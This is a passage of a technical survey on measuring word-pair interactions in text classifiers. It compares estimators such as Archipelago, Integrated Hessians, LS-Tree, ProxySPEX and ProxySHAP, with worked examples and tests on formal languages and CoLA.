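A case study used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model matched the prompt to the famous original and answered that instead. This explanation fits the result, but they didn't test it by rewording those four words. They also note that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse, and that it may still need too many calls for expensive models.

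### Tree surrogates

A surrogate is a model that approximates the classifier's scores with less compute. It is trained on the sampled coalitions, and its interactions are then computed exactly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) bounds the resulting error. If the surrogate's score is within ε of the true score for every coalition, its pairwise interactions are off by at most 4ε, because a discrete derivative contains four scores. A surrogate whose scores are all within 0.1 of the true ones could therefore still have an interaction of 0.4 where the classifier has none. The paper uses a tensor network, a compressed table of all coalitions' scores, and tests it on tabular data. For text, decision trees are the more common choice.

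A decision tree predicts the score through a sequence of checks for particular words. It represents an interaction between "good" and "not" when the effect of "good" on the prediction depends on whether "not" is present. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each trained on the errors of the ones before it. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits boosted trees to the scores of randomly masked texts and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients. It then keeps the largest coefficients (about 200 were enough in the paper's tests) and optionally re-estimates them by regression.

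Trees suit this task if interactions are hierarchical, which means that when a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning. They ran SPEX until it reached an R² above 0.9 and then looked at the sets with the strongest coefficients. More than 80 per cent of the subsets formed by removing one member from these sets were also among the strongest. This supports using trees, although the result depends on SPEX having found the right sets.

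The hierarchy matters for pairs because a tree splits on one word at a time. It splits on "not" early only if that split improves the prediction by itself. The tree may therefore miss two words that have a strong effect together but no average effect of their own, because splitting on either one first doesn't improve the prediction.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer examples from the three SPEX datasets and on image captions, using 2 to 8 times n log₂ n model calls, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of a lasso with only single-word terms, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. The time saving was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time. The same research group developed SPEX and ProxySPEX, so these comparisons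 are not independent.

### Correcting the surrogate with ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits boosted trees but computes the interactions directly from the leaves, the end points that hold the trees' predictions. For the BII, a leaf counts only if the path to it tests for both words. The leaf contributes its predicted score, halved once for each additional word on the path. The sign is plus if the path requires both words to be present or both to be absent, and minus if it requires one present and the other absent. This was up to 10,000 times faster than computing the interactions through the Fourier coefficients, and similar formulas work for the SII, Faith-Shap and several other indices.

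A tree for the example game might split only on "not" and "good". Its four leaves predict the average score in each case: 0 with neither, −1.0 with "not", 2.15 with "good" and −1.55 with both. The interaction is −1.55 + 1.0 − 2.15 + 0 = −2.70, which is the correct BII. But because the tree does not use "all" or "that", its SII is also −2.70, while the true SII is −2.60.

ProxySHAP can correct such an error by applying the reuse estimator to the residuals, the differences between the classifier's scores and the tree's predictions. In this example, the SII of the residuals is +0.10, exactly the amount missing from the tree's estimate. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 1.47 for the raw scores, so their interactions can be estimated with much less noise.

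The correction adds noise to every pair, even those the tree got right. Whether it helps depends on the number of calls and the length of the text. The variance limit for SII estimates is proportional to n/m for pairs and nᵏ⁻¹/m for sets of k words. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of calls is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their experiments with 35,000 calls, it improved pairwise SII estimates for up to 90 players, but BII estimates only up to about 35. The variance limit assumes that the correction uses different coalitions from those used to train the trees. ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions for both because separating them gave worse results. An interval calculated from the residuals would therefore be too narrow, since the trees were already fitted to those coalitions.

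The benchmark covers 54 datasets, most with 30 explained examples. For up to 25 players, Thies and colleagues scored all coalitions to obtain the true interactions. For larger tabular datasets, they explained models that were themselves boosted trees, whose interactions they could calculate exactly. They measured the relative squared error, the sum of the squared errors over all interactions divided by the sum of the squared true values. Reporting zero for every pair would give an error of 1. The measure depends mostly on the strongest interactions, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a method ranks weak pairs correctly.

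ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most cases, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was better on some datasets with about 30 features when many model calls were allowed, and a linear surrogate with pair terms sometimes had lower error than the tree surrogates. These results are good evidence that surrogates reduce the number of model calls needed, but the size of the advantage is less certain for text. Only one of the test cases is a text classifier, DistilBERT on reviews cut to 14 words, which is short enough to score all 16,384 coalitions directly. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that tree surrogates have an advantage when the explained model is also made of trees, although ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks.

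They are also benchmarking their own method. Some of them worked on SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ, so they had no obvious reason to treat those methods unfairly. They ran ProxySPEX, which comes from a different group, with default tree settings instead of its usual search for better ones. This let both methods use the same trees, but the comparison doesn't show ProxySPEX at its best. An independent test on sentences of 20 to 60 words would be more useful to people who study text than tests on more tabular datasets.

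### A procedure for one sentence

The analyst should first time a few hundred calls on random coalitions to see how many calls are feasible and how much the scores vary. If scoring every coalition is feasible, the index can be computed exactly. Otherwise, the number of calls needed depends on the smallest interaction worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 1, plain reuse needs (3.65 × 4/0.3)² ≈ 2,400 calls to bring the limit for 190 pairs down to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it needs about 5,300. Regression usually needs fewer, so these numbers are a cautious starting point.

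The choice of estimator depends on the length of the text. For sentences of up to about 60 words, a pairwise regression is accurate enough and easy to check if the number of model calls is several times the number of coefficients. For longer texts, a tree surrogate is the first thing to try, and the ProxySHAP correction is worth adding only when the number of calls is large. When calls were few, Thies and colleagues got better results with 2,000 shallow trees than with the default of 100 deeper ones. The reuse estimator is noisier than either the regression or the surrogate, but it is unbiased and takes only a few lines of code, so it is a good check on both. The open-source library shapiq implements permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX.

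The next step is to repeat the whole estimate with at least five new random seeds, each of which draws new coalitions. The standard deviation of a pair's estimates across the runs, divided by the square root of the number of runs, is the standard error of their average. This method works for any estimator, including those with no formula for the standard error, but it measures only random error. If a tree surrogate systematically misses a pair, it will miss it in every run, so the standard error can be small even though the estimate is wrong.

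One can check convergence by doubling the number of calls and comparing the estimates. If the reuse estimator has a standard error of 0.09 at 2,000 calls, going to 4,000 should typically move an estimate by about 0.06. If many estimates move by more than twice that, the sample is still too small or a few extreme scores dominate it. For a surrogate, one should also compare its predictions with the classifier's scores on a few hundred new coalitions, and check whether removing the pair terms makes the predictions worse.

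The strongest pairs need to be measured again with new coalitions, because the largest of 190 noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated by chance. Pair-by-pair sampling is the better method at this stage. Measuring ten pairs in 50 contexts each takes 2,000 calls, and if the discrete derivatives have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07. The correction for multiple tests now covers ten pairs instead of 190, so the limit is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.2.

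The report should list each of these pairs with its interval. It should also state which index the analyst used, what replaced the removed words, the number of model calls and seeds, and how many pairs the analyst examined before selecting the ten. The interval covers only the error from sampling coalitions, so more calls make it narrower even if the scores mostly reflect how the classifier reacts to masks.

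## Cheaper detectors that do not compute the full index

Estimating the index takes about 2,000 model calls for a 20-word sentence, or about two million for a thousand reviews of that length. Several older tools detect interacting words with less computation. Some measure fewer contexts or use the network's gradients, and others score only phrases. Each shortcut makes certain interactions hard or impossible to find.

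### Archipelago

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2020, measures the discrete derivative of every pair in only two contexts, the full sentence and the empty one. It squares the two results and averages them:

$$\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For "not" and "good" in the example game, the derivatives are −1.8 and −3.0, so the score is (3.24 + 9.00)/2 = 6.12.

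| Pair | Full sentence | Empty context | Archipelago score | BII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −1.8 | −3.0 | 6.12 | −2.70 |
| all, that | +1.8 | 0 | 1.62 | +0.60 |
| all, good | +1.8 | 0 | 1.62 | +0.60 |
| that, good | +1.8 | 0 | 1.62 | +0.60 |
| not, all | +1.2 | 0 | 0.72 | +0.30 |
| not, that | +1.2 | 0 | 0.72 | +0.30 |

Here the ranking is the same as for the BII. Squaring loses the sign, but it also prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. The comment filter that reacts to any two of three insults has an SII and a BII of 0 for every pair, while its Archipelago score is 1. The tool computes the signed derivatives anyway, so printing both is better than printing only the average of their squares.

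This takes n² + n + 2 model calls for n words, which is 422 calls for 20 words, 3,662 for 60, and 10,102 for 100. At 100 words, a tree surrogate usually takes less compute.

Archipelago misses interactions that appear only when some of the other words are present and others are absent. Suppose a filter is applied to "will kill you Mario" and adds 3.0 to the threat score if "will", "kill" and "you" are present and "Mario" is absent. "Kill" and "you" don't interact in the empty context because "will" is missing, and they don't interact in the full sentence because "Mario" is present. Their discrete derivative is 3.0 when "will" is the only other word present and 0 otherwise, so their BII is 0.75, but Archipelago gives 0.

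Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed interactions of more than three words don't occur, because a filler like "_" has no meaning that could interact with real words. This assumption isn't safe, because in the example the absence of "Mario" matters even though the filler means nothing.

Their evidence for the assumption is that the list of top pairs settles quickly as contexts are added. On BERT, adding the empty context to the full sentence changed the list of the five or ten strongest pairs substantially, while adding random contexts after that changed it much less. But each added context has less weight in the average (a third for the third context, a quarter for the fourth), so the list was likely to settle anyway. The large first change also suggests that many pairs interact strongly in just one of the first two contexts.

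They also tested the detector on artificial functions of 40 inputs, some with an effect that requires 20 particular inputs at once. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the sampled SII did no better than guessing. A pair's interaction shows up only when the other 18 inputs are present, which is always true in the full context but almost never in a random one. They designed these functions to suit the detector's two contexts. A formal language is a fairer test because its rules determine the true interactions independently of the detector.

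### Importance and attribution

Tsang and colleagues use two measures. To find pairs, they use the interaction itself, which they call importance. To display the pairs, they use the words' total effect on the score, which they call attribution. After detection, Archipelago merges overlapping pairs into sets that share no words. It gives each set S the score v(S) − v(∅), where v(S) is computed with all words outside S removed.

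If only the strongest pair in the example game counts as an interaction, the sets are "not, good", "all" and "that", with scores of −2.0, 0 and 0. These sum to −2.0, but the sentence scores −0.2. The scores are guaranteed to sum to the prediction if the sets account for every interaction, but in this game that means merging all four words into one set, whose score of −0.2 only repeats the prediction. The analyst therefore has to set a threshold for which pairs count. Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for text and built a slider for changing the threshold.

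The slider can mislead because every word in a set takes the set's colour. In a review that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style", "predictable" and "but" were negative alone and turned positive once they joined a set with the words of praise. This doesn't mean that the classifier scores "predictable" itself as positive.

A set's score also isn't evidence of an interaction. The set "the, awful" may score −2.0 entirely because of "awful".

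In their main text experiment, Tsang and colleagues used BERT and correlated the highest and lowest 10 per cent of each method's scores with human sentiment labels for phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago's set score, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the SII. The low figures are expected, because pairs like "bad, awful" can interact positively. The experiment supports using the set score for display, but it can't show whether Archipelago found the right pairs.

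### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, the gradient method that Janizek and colleagues applied to DistilBERT, starts from a reference input x′, such as zero vectors in place of the words' embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way it computes second derivatives, which measure how a small change in one input alters the effect of a small change in another:

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

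An embedding consists of many numbers, so the value for two words is the sum over all pairs of their numbers.

To apply this to the example game, we need scores for partly present words. The simplest choice multiplies each Möbius coefficient by how far each of its words is present, so "good" at half strength adds 1.0. The second derivative for "not" and "good" at a fraction s of the path is then −3 + 1.2s², and the double integral gives −3/4 + 1.2/16 = −0.675. This is far smaller in magnitude than any index in the previous comparison because the method divides a k-word effect into k² equal parts, including one for each word with itself. Half of a pure two-word effect therefore goes to these single-word parts, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects. The values sum to the difference between the real and reference scores, but only their ranking is comparable with that of an index.

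The path is needed because a classifier's score may be flat at the real input. If several strong words have already pushed the score to its maximum, small changes have almost no effect and the second derivatives are near zero, even though the words interacted as the score rose. Simpler methods that use only the real input can therefore miss the interaction.

Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points along the path were enough for most problems and that fewer than 300 always sufficed. Each point takes more computation than a model call because the software has to compute second derivatives by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network. In their timings on a small network, the method was slower than the other methods with few inputs and faster with many. A sampled SII would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs. Unlike the reuse estimator,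 that estimator did not share scores between pairs, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage today.

The method needs the network's weights, which rules out most commercial models. It also fails on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining. BERT and DistilBERT already use a smooth function. A harder problem for text is that the path runs through embeddings that match no word, such as "30 per cent of *not*". The network's output for these inputs may be as unrepresentative as its output for masked text.

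### LS-Tree

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses grammar to reduce the number of coalitions. A parser divides the sentence into nested phrases, down to single words, and the classifier scores each once, with padding in place of the other words. A regression then finds the word scores whose sums best match the phrase scores. Fitting all coalitions this way would give the Banzhaf values, but LS-Tree fits only the phrases in the tree.

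Suppose the parser splits the example sentence into "not" and "all that good", and then splits the second part into "all that" and "good". The tree has seven nodes: four words, two shorter phrases and the sentence. To measure the interaction between "not" and "all that good", the method fits the word scores twice, first without the full sentence and then with it.

| Word | Without the full sentence | With it | Change |
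|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.000 | −1.600 | −0.600 |
| all | +0.075 | 0 | −0.075 |
| that | +0.075 | 0 | −0.075 |
| good | +2.225 | +2.000 | −0.225 |

The signed interaction is the sum of the changes, −0.975. The discrete derivative of "not" with "all that good" as one unit is −0.2 + 1.0 − 2.6 + 0 = −1.8, so the regression's result is roughly half that value. The fitted scores of −1.6 for "not" and +2.0 for "good" are also far from their Banzhaf values, −2.35 and +0.8. The connection to Banzhaf explains the choice of fitting rule, but it doesn't make the results good approximations.

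LS-Tree compares only siblings, meaning phrases with the same parent in the parse tree. It finds that "not" interacts with "all that good", but it can't attribute the interaction to "good". A parsing error changes which interactions it can find, and it never directly compares words in distant parts of a sentence. But it needs only about 40 model calls for a 20-word sentence.

Chen and Jordan used this method to compare BERT with two older kinds of network on film and restaurant reviews. On SST, the node that joins "not" to its neighbours had about 1.7 times the average interaction score in all three networks. But BERT's average was much higher, so its interactions with "not" were about twice as strong as the convolutional network's. In one review where "while" meant "whereas", BERT's score at the node joining "while" to its neighbours was 2.2 times the average. In two reviews where "while"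 referred to time, it was less than a tenth of the average. Three reviews are only an illustration, but they show that the score can depend on a word's meaning as well as its spelling.

### Contextual decomposition and Sampling and Occlusion

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a memory. The method runs the full text through the network and divides each internal value into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words. The interaction of two neighbouring phrases is the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its parts. The method removes no words, so masks can't distort the result.

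The division is approximate, however, because the network's functions are not additive. Suppose a phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. If the other words contribute 0, the phrase's share of the output is tanh(1) = 0.76. If they also contribute 1, the method averages over the two orders of adding the contributions, and the phrase's share falls to 0.48. The phrase's "own" score therefore depends on its context. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out another source of error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions, and detecting interactions depends on that division.

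For phrases with a negation in SST, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated phrase from the score of the whole phrase. These differences clearly separated cases like "isn't a bad film" from cases like "isn't very interesting", whereas the scores from deleting words overlapped around zero. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned something about negation, though the labels again came from human annotators.

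*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced Sampling and Occlusion, which works with any classifier. A language model replaces the words near a phrase with plausible alternatives. For each version, the method measures how much the classifier's score changes when padding replaces the phrase, then averages these changes. With the paper's 20 samples, this takes 40 model calls per phrase, or 120 for the interaction between two adjacent phrases. As with other words chosen to fit the context, these alternatives can make the result reflect patterns of English as well as the classifier's behavior.

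On BERT, Jin and colleagues report a correlation with the human phrase labels of 0.66 for Sampling and Occlusion and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. On an LSTM, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.47. When they gave BERT the phrase alone, which is essentially Archipelago's set score, the correlation was only 0.49. In the experiment by Tsang and colleagues, however, the set score did better than Sampling and Occlusion, 0.84 to 0.79. Jin and colleagues removed words by hiding them with the attention mask, while Tsang and colleagues replaced them with underscores. The two groups also selected different phrases. Either difference could have reversed the order, so neither result establishes which method is better.

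Both methods score only unbroken stretches of text. They can measure "not" with "good" in "not good", but in the example sentence they also have to include the words between them, "all that". HEDGE, the phrase-splitting method of Chen, Zheng and Ji, has the same restriction. Jin and colleagues found little benefit from resampling words far from the phrase and took this as a sign that distant words seldom interact. A review that praises a film ironically and reveals the irony ten words later would be an exception.

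### Filtering first, then estimating

The table compares the work for a 20-word sentence. It has 210 unbroken phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence.

| Detector | Work | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 422 model calls | any pair, in two contexts |
| Integrated Hessians | second derivatives at 50 to 300 points | any pair, along one path |
| LS-Tree | about 40 model calls | sibling phrases |
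| Contextual decomposition | one modified run per phrase | adjacent phrases |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 8,400 model calls for all phrases | adjacent phrases |

A detector that does not compute the full index is good enough as a first filter when the aim is to find some strong interactions and missing a few does little harm, as when an analyst looks for recurring patterns in a thousand reviews. An auditor who wants to show that two particular words do not interact should measure that pair directly, whatever the filter's result. The filter saves little for a single sentence of 20 words, since a pairwise regression with 2,000 model calls already covers every pair.

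Archipelago is the best general filter for sentences because it covers all pairs and works with any model. One can rank the pairs by the larger of their two absolute derivatives, so that a pair can qualify by interacting in either context, then keep the top ten and add any pairs of prior interest. Sampling new contexts separately for each of these pairs then gives an estimate of its SII or BII.

The filter also needs checking. For a few sentences of up to 14 words, the analyst can score every coalition, compute the exact index, and count how many of the ten strongest pairs the filter shortlisted. For longer sentences, the analyst can check a random sample of rejected pairs instead. If one of ten pairs sampled from 180 rejects interacts strongly, the filter has probably missed many more among the other 170.

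Estimating the shortlisted pairs from the same samples used to select them would inflate the estimates. If none of the 190 pairs interacts and each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, the ten largest estimates will still average about 0.21 in absolute value by chance. If the analyst tests these ten on the same samples and corrects for only ten tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60 per cent when the errors are independent. Using new samples for the ten pairs brings the average error back to zero and the chance of a false alarm down to the intended 5 per cent.

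Archipelago's derivatives have no sampling error, but using them to select pairs can still mislead. A pair that interacts by −1.5 in the full sentence may have been shortlisted because that context is exceptional, and its average interaction over all contexts could be near zero. If the two derivatives are reused in the final index, they must be given the weight that the index assigns to their contexts, not treated as two random draws.

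Testing a claim about a classifier in general requires new texts as well as new coalitions. An analyst who searches a thousand reviews for interacting pairs, such as "not" and "good", should choose the pairs on one half of the reviews and measure them on the other, because a pair can also stand out by chance in the particular reviews that contain it.

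## Testing the method on models whose interactions are known

An interaction can appear consistently across new coalitions and new reviews and still be wrong, because a faulty method repeats its error every time. Nobody knows which words an ordinary classifier combines, so researchers check the method on cases they construct to have a known answer. The table lists four such tests, starting with the most artificial.

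| Test | Known in advance | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Invented game | every score and every index | the classifier and the replacement |
| Hand-built network | how the network processes ordinary inputs | whether trained networks behave similarly |
| Network trained on a formal rule | the rule that determines the labels | natural language |
| Text classifier with a planted word pair | one strong interaction | every interaction that nobody planted |

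### Invented games

An invented game can test the code without any text. The tester chooses Möbius coefficients for some sets of words, then calculates the coalition scores and true indices from them. The four-word example game is one such test. Code passes if it returns −2.60 for the SII of "not" and "good" and −2.70 for their BII. If it returns −0.675 for the BII, it is missing the factor of four.

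A larger game, with 20 words, ten interacting pairs and a few larger interacting sets, can also test the error estimates. If one repeats the estimation 200 times with new coalitions, about 190 of the 95 per cent intervals for a given pair should contain its true value. The pairs that don't interact show how often the procedure detects an interaction where there is none.

Some of the games should be hard for the estimator. For example, two words could each have a coefficient of +1 and their pair a coefficient of −2. Each word then raises the score by 1 when the other is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present, so each word's average effect is zero and a tree surrogate may miss the interaction. Who designs the games also matters, since Archipelago's perfect ranking came from functions its developers had built to suit it.

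Invented games test only the estimator. They involve no network and no replacement for removed words, so an estimator can pass all these tests and still give useless results on a real classifier that handles masked input poorly.

### Hand-built networks

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the parameters of four small LSTMs by hand instead of training them. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c, with gaps allowed. The string "aacb" qualifies because an a comes before the b. Two of the networks solve this task without error, one by using seven counters and the other by imitating a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads.

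Hao tested five methods that score single letters, and all five produced wrong heatmaps for some networks. On "aacb", the methods marked the irrelevant c or left out at least one a. The gradient-based methods also gave visibly different results for nearly identical networks. Hao didn't test interaction indices, but one can test them on the same networks.

The answer key then has to give the index values, not just list the relevant letters. Suppose the network accepts a string if it contains the b and at least one of two a's, and the score is 1 if it accepts and 0 otherwise. Removing one a from the full string changes nothing, so a method that removes one letter at a time correctly gives both a's a score of zero, even though they matter. The Möbius coefficients are +1 for each a with the b and −1 for all three letters together. Under both the SII and the BII, each a therefore interacts with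 the b by +0.5, and the two a's interact with each other by −0.5. Someone who expected only the a–b pairs to interact would wrongly count the −0.5 as an error.

A hand-built network also produces an output when it receives a zero vector or a mask, and the rule for letters doesn't determine that output. The designer can work it out from the parameters, but a trained network may respond quite differently. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformers, which makes similar tests possible for that architecture. The compiled networks are still unlike trained ones.

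### Networks trained on a rule

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained deliberately small networks, with one layer and 20 hidden units, to distinguish well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones. They continued training until the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and test strings. They argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only if it relies on the rule that generated the strings, so detected interactions can be checked against the dependencies in that rule. They publish the results for LSTMs and report similar ones for transformers.

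Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol that has a true partner, they rank its interactions with all the other symbols and record the partner's position, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. The score is the average of these positions, and random numbers give about 0.5. In a string of 20 symbols, a score of 0.9 means that the partner is on average about two places below the top.

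Because the measure depends only on order, it doesn't show whether an interaction has the right size, or whether a method reports large interactions where there are none. As defined, it also ranks signed values, so a strongly negative interaction comes last. In the example game, "good" has the lowest BII of all the partners of "not", so the pair would score 0. For sentiment, it is better to rank absolute values.

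The first language follows an identity rule, in which the first two symbols of each string are the same and the rest are random. Corrupted strings have one of the first two symbols changed, for example from "aabcb" to "cabcb". Only the first two symbols matter, so a good method should give that pair the strongest interaction. The columns show what replaced the removed symbols.

| Method | Zero vector | Symbols from well-formed strings | Symbols from corrupted strings |
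|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Group ablation is the change in the score when both symbols are removed together. Even on this simple rule, no method was perfect with a zero vector, but the SII and Shapley-Taylor were perfect with both kinds of sampled symbols.

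Archipelago's swing from 0.24 to 1.00 may come from its set score, which measures how much a replacement string improves when the original pair is put back. Putting back two identical symbols at the start repairs a corrupted string but can't improve one that is already well formed.

The second language consists of strings of properly nested round and square brackets, up to 20 symbols long and four levels deep. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted a string by changing one bracket into any other. They also tried a bracket swap designed for this task, which turns each round bracket into a square one and vice versa without changing whether it opens or closes.

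| Method | Zero vector | Bracket swap | Independent samples | Context-fitting samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – |

The brackets in each independent sample in this table are drawn together from the training strings. Drawing each bracket separately gave worse results, with 0.876 for the SII. Integrated Hessians reached at most 0.837, and Archipelago at most 0.554, with corrupted strings as the replacement.

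The SII formula is the same in every column, so the rise in its score from 0.555 to 1.000 comes entirely from changing what replaces a removed bracket. In a 20-bracket string, a score of 0.555 ranks the matching bracket about ninth out of 19. The index may well have correctly described how the network reacted to zero vectors, but training had not taught the network to treat a zero vector as a missing bracket.

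Jumelet and Zuidema also tested palindromes, where each symbol in the first half has a partner in the second. The SII scored 0.472 with a zero vector, 0.933 with a fixed exchange of symbols, and 1.000 with both independent and context-fitting samples. A task-specific replacement is therefore not always best.

### What the bracket results imply

We can calculate what the SII should be in this test for the string "([])" and a perfect classifier, which gives 1 to a well-formed string and 0 to any other. With the bracket swap as the replacement, a coalition produces a well-formed string exactly when each matching pair is either wholly original or wholly swapped. The next table gives the discrete derivatives in the four contexts formed by the other two brackets.

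| Pair | Neither other bracket | One | The other | Both | SII | BII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, such as "(" and ")" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Non-matching, such as "(" and "[" | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The SII correctly ranks the matching pair first. Non-matching brackets also have an SII of 0.33, because the string is well formed only if all its pairs match at once. These values don't affect the average relative rank, but a test that counted every nonzero interaction between non-matching brackets as a false alarm would wrongly penalise the SII.

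The BII seems to separate matching brackets from other pairs more clearly in the short string, but it is close to zero for both in a long one. With ten matching pairs, the SII is 0.23 for matching brackets and 0.10 for other pairs, while the BII is 0.004 and 0. A few thousand sampled coalitions are too few to detect an interaction of 0.004 reliably. A rule that requires many conditions at once is therefore a poor test of the BII when the score is 0 or 1. Jumelet and Zuidema did not include the BII in their comparison.

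The same calculation makes Archipelago look better than its score of 0.528 does. Its two derivatives, in the full and the empty context, are both 2 for matching brackets and both 1 for other pairs, so ranking pairs by them would give a perfect result. But Jumelet and Zuidema tested the whole procedure, including the merging of pairs into sets. Since non-matching brackets interact too, merging can easily put the entire string into one set. Their result is a reason not to rely on the merged sets, but weak evidence against using the two derivatives as a filter.

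Perfect accuracy is also less informative than Jumelet and Zuidema suggest. Changing a single bracket in a valid string always leaves unequal numbers of "(" and ")" or of "[" and "]", so a network could reject every corrupted string by comparing these counts, without tracking which bracket matches which. Such a network would wrongly accept "([)]".

The bracket-swap results suggest that the networks learned to match brackets. If a network only counted them, "(" would interact as strongly with "[" as with ")" in "([])", so the SII couldn't have reached 1.000. Anyone repeating the experiment should still include corrupted strings with balanced counts, because otherwise a low score could mean that the network never learned the rule.

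### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa on CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or not. They kept sentences of at most 14 tokens, short enough to compute the SII and Shapley-Taylor exactly, and left out sentences with words that the tokeniser splits. They checked the interactions against the output of a parser, which links each word to its grammatical parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". A method scored well if each word's strongest interaction was with its parent.

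| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Words sampled one by one | Words sampled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The zero vector was the best replacement here, although it was the worst for the SII on brackets. Replacement words sampled together did worse than those sampled one by one, which also reverses the order on brackets. In a 14-word sentence, SII scores of 0.668 to 0.746 mean that the parent ranks fourth or fifth out of 13 on average.

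Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, meaning that a method's success on a small artificial task may not carry over to a large language model. They suggest that either results on formal languages don't predict results on English, or they do but RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than expected. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because the parse tree describes the sentence and nobody knows whether RoBERTa uses it.

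Even the scores above 0.5 are hard to interpret. Many words stand next to their parent, so a method that always ranked neighbours first would also beat chance. Group ablation has the highest score in the table, 0.757, although it doesn't isolate interactions. In a purely additive classifier, the effect of removing two words together is the sum of their separate effects, so group ablation ranks a word's partners by their importance alone. If removing the main verb has the largest effect, group ablation will rank the verb highly for every other word, including the verb's own dependents. A comparison with rankings based on distance and on single-word importance would show how much of the agreement depends on interactions.

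The agreement with grammar, measured by a sentence's average relative rank, also correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's acceptability prediction.

Comparing interactions with human annotations, like comparing them with parse trees, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) makes this comparison for eight Gemma 3 language models, checking how many human-annotated pairs, such as "not bad", appear among the strongest interactions.

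### Interactions in the data and in the model

An interaction can exist in the rule that produced the data but not in the model trained on that data, or the other way round. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) separates the two in a benchmark of eight functions of eight numerical features, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, where only x₃ and x₄ interact. Oh applied each explanation method first to the function itself, then to a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network trained on 3,000 noisy examples from that function.

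One of the methods, k-SII, gives pairs the same scores as the SII when pairs are the largest sets it scores. If k pairs truly interact, precision is the share of the k highest-ranked pairs that truly interact. The last column shows the largest score of any pair for a function with no interactions, in standard deviations of the output.

| Explained model | Precision of k-SII | Largest interaction for the additive function |
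|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.000 | 0.000 |
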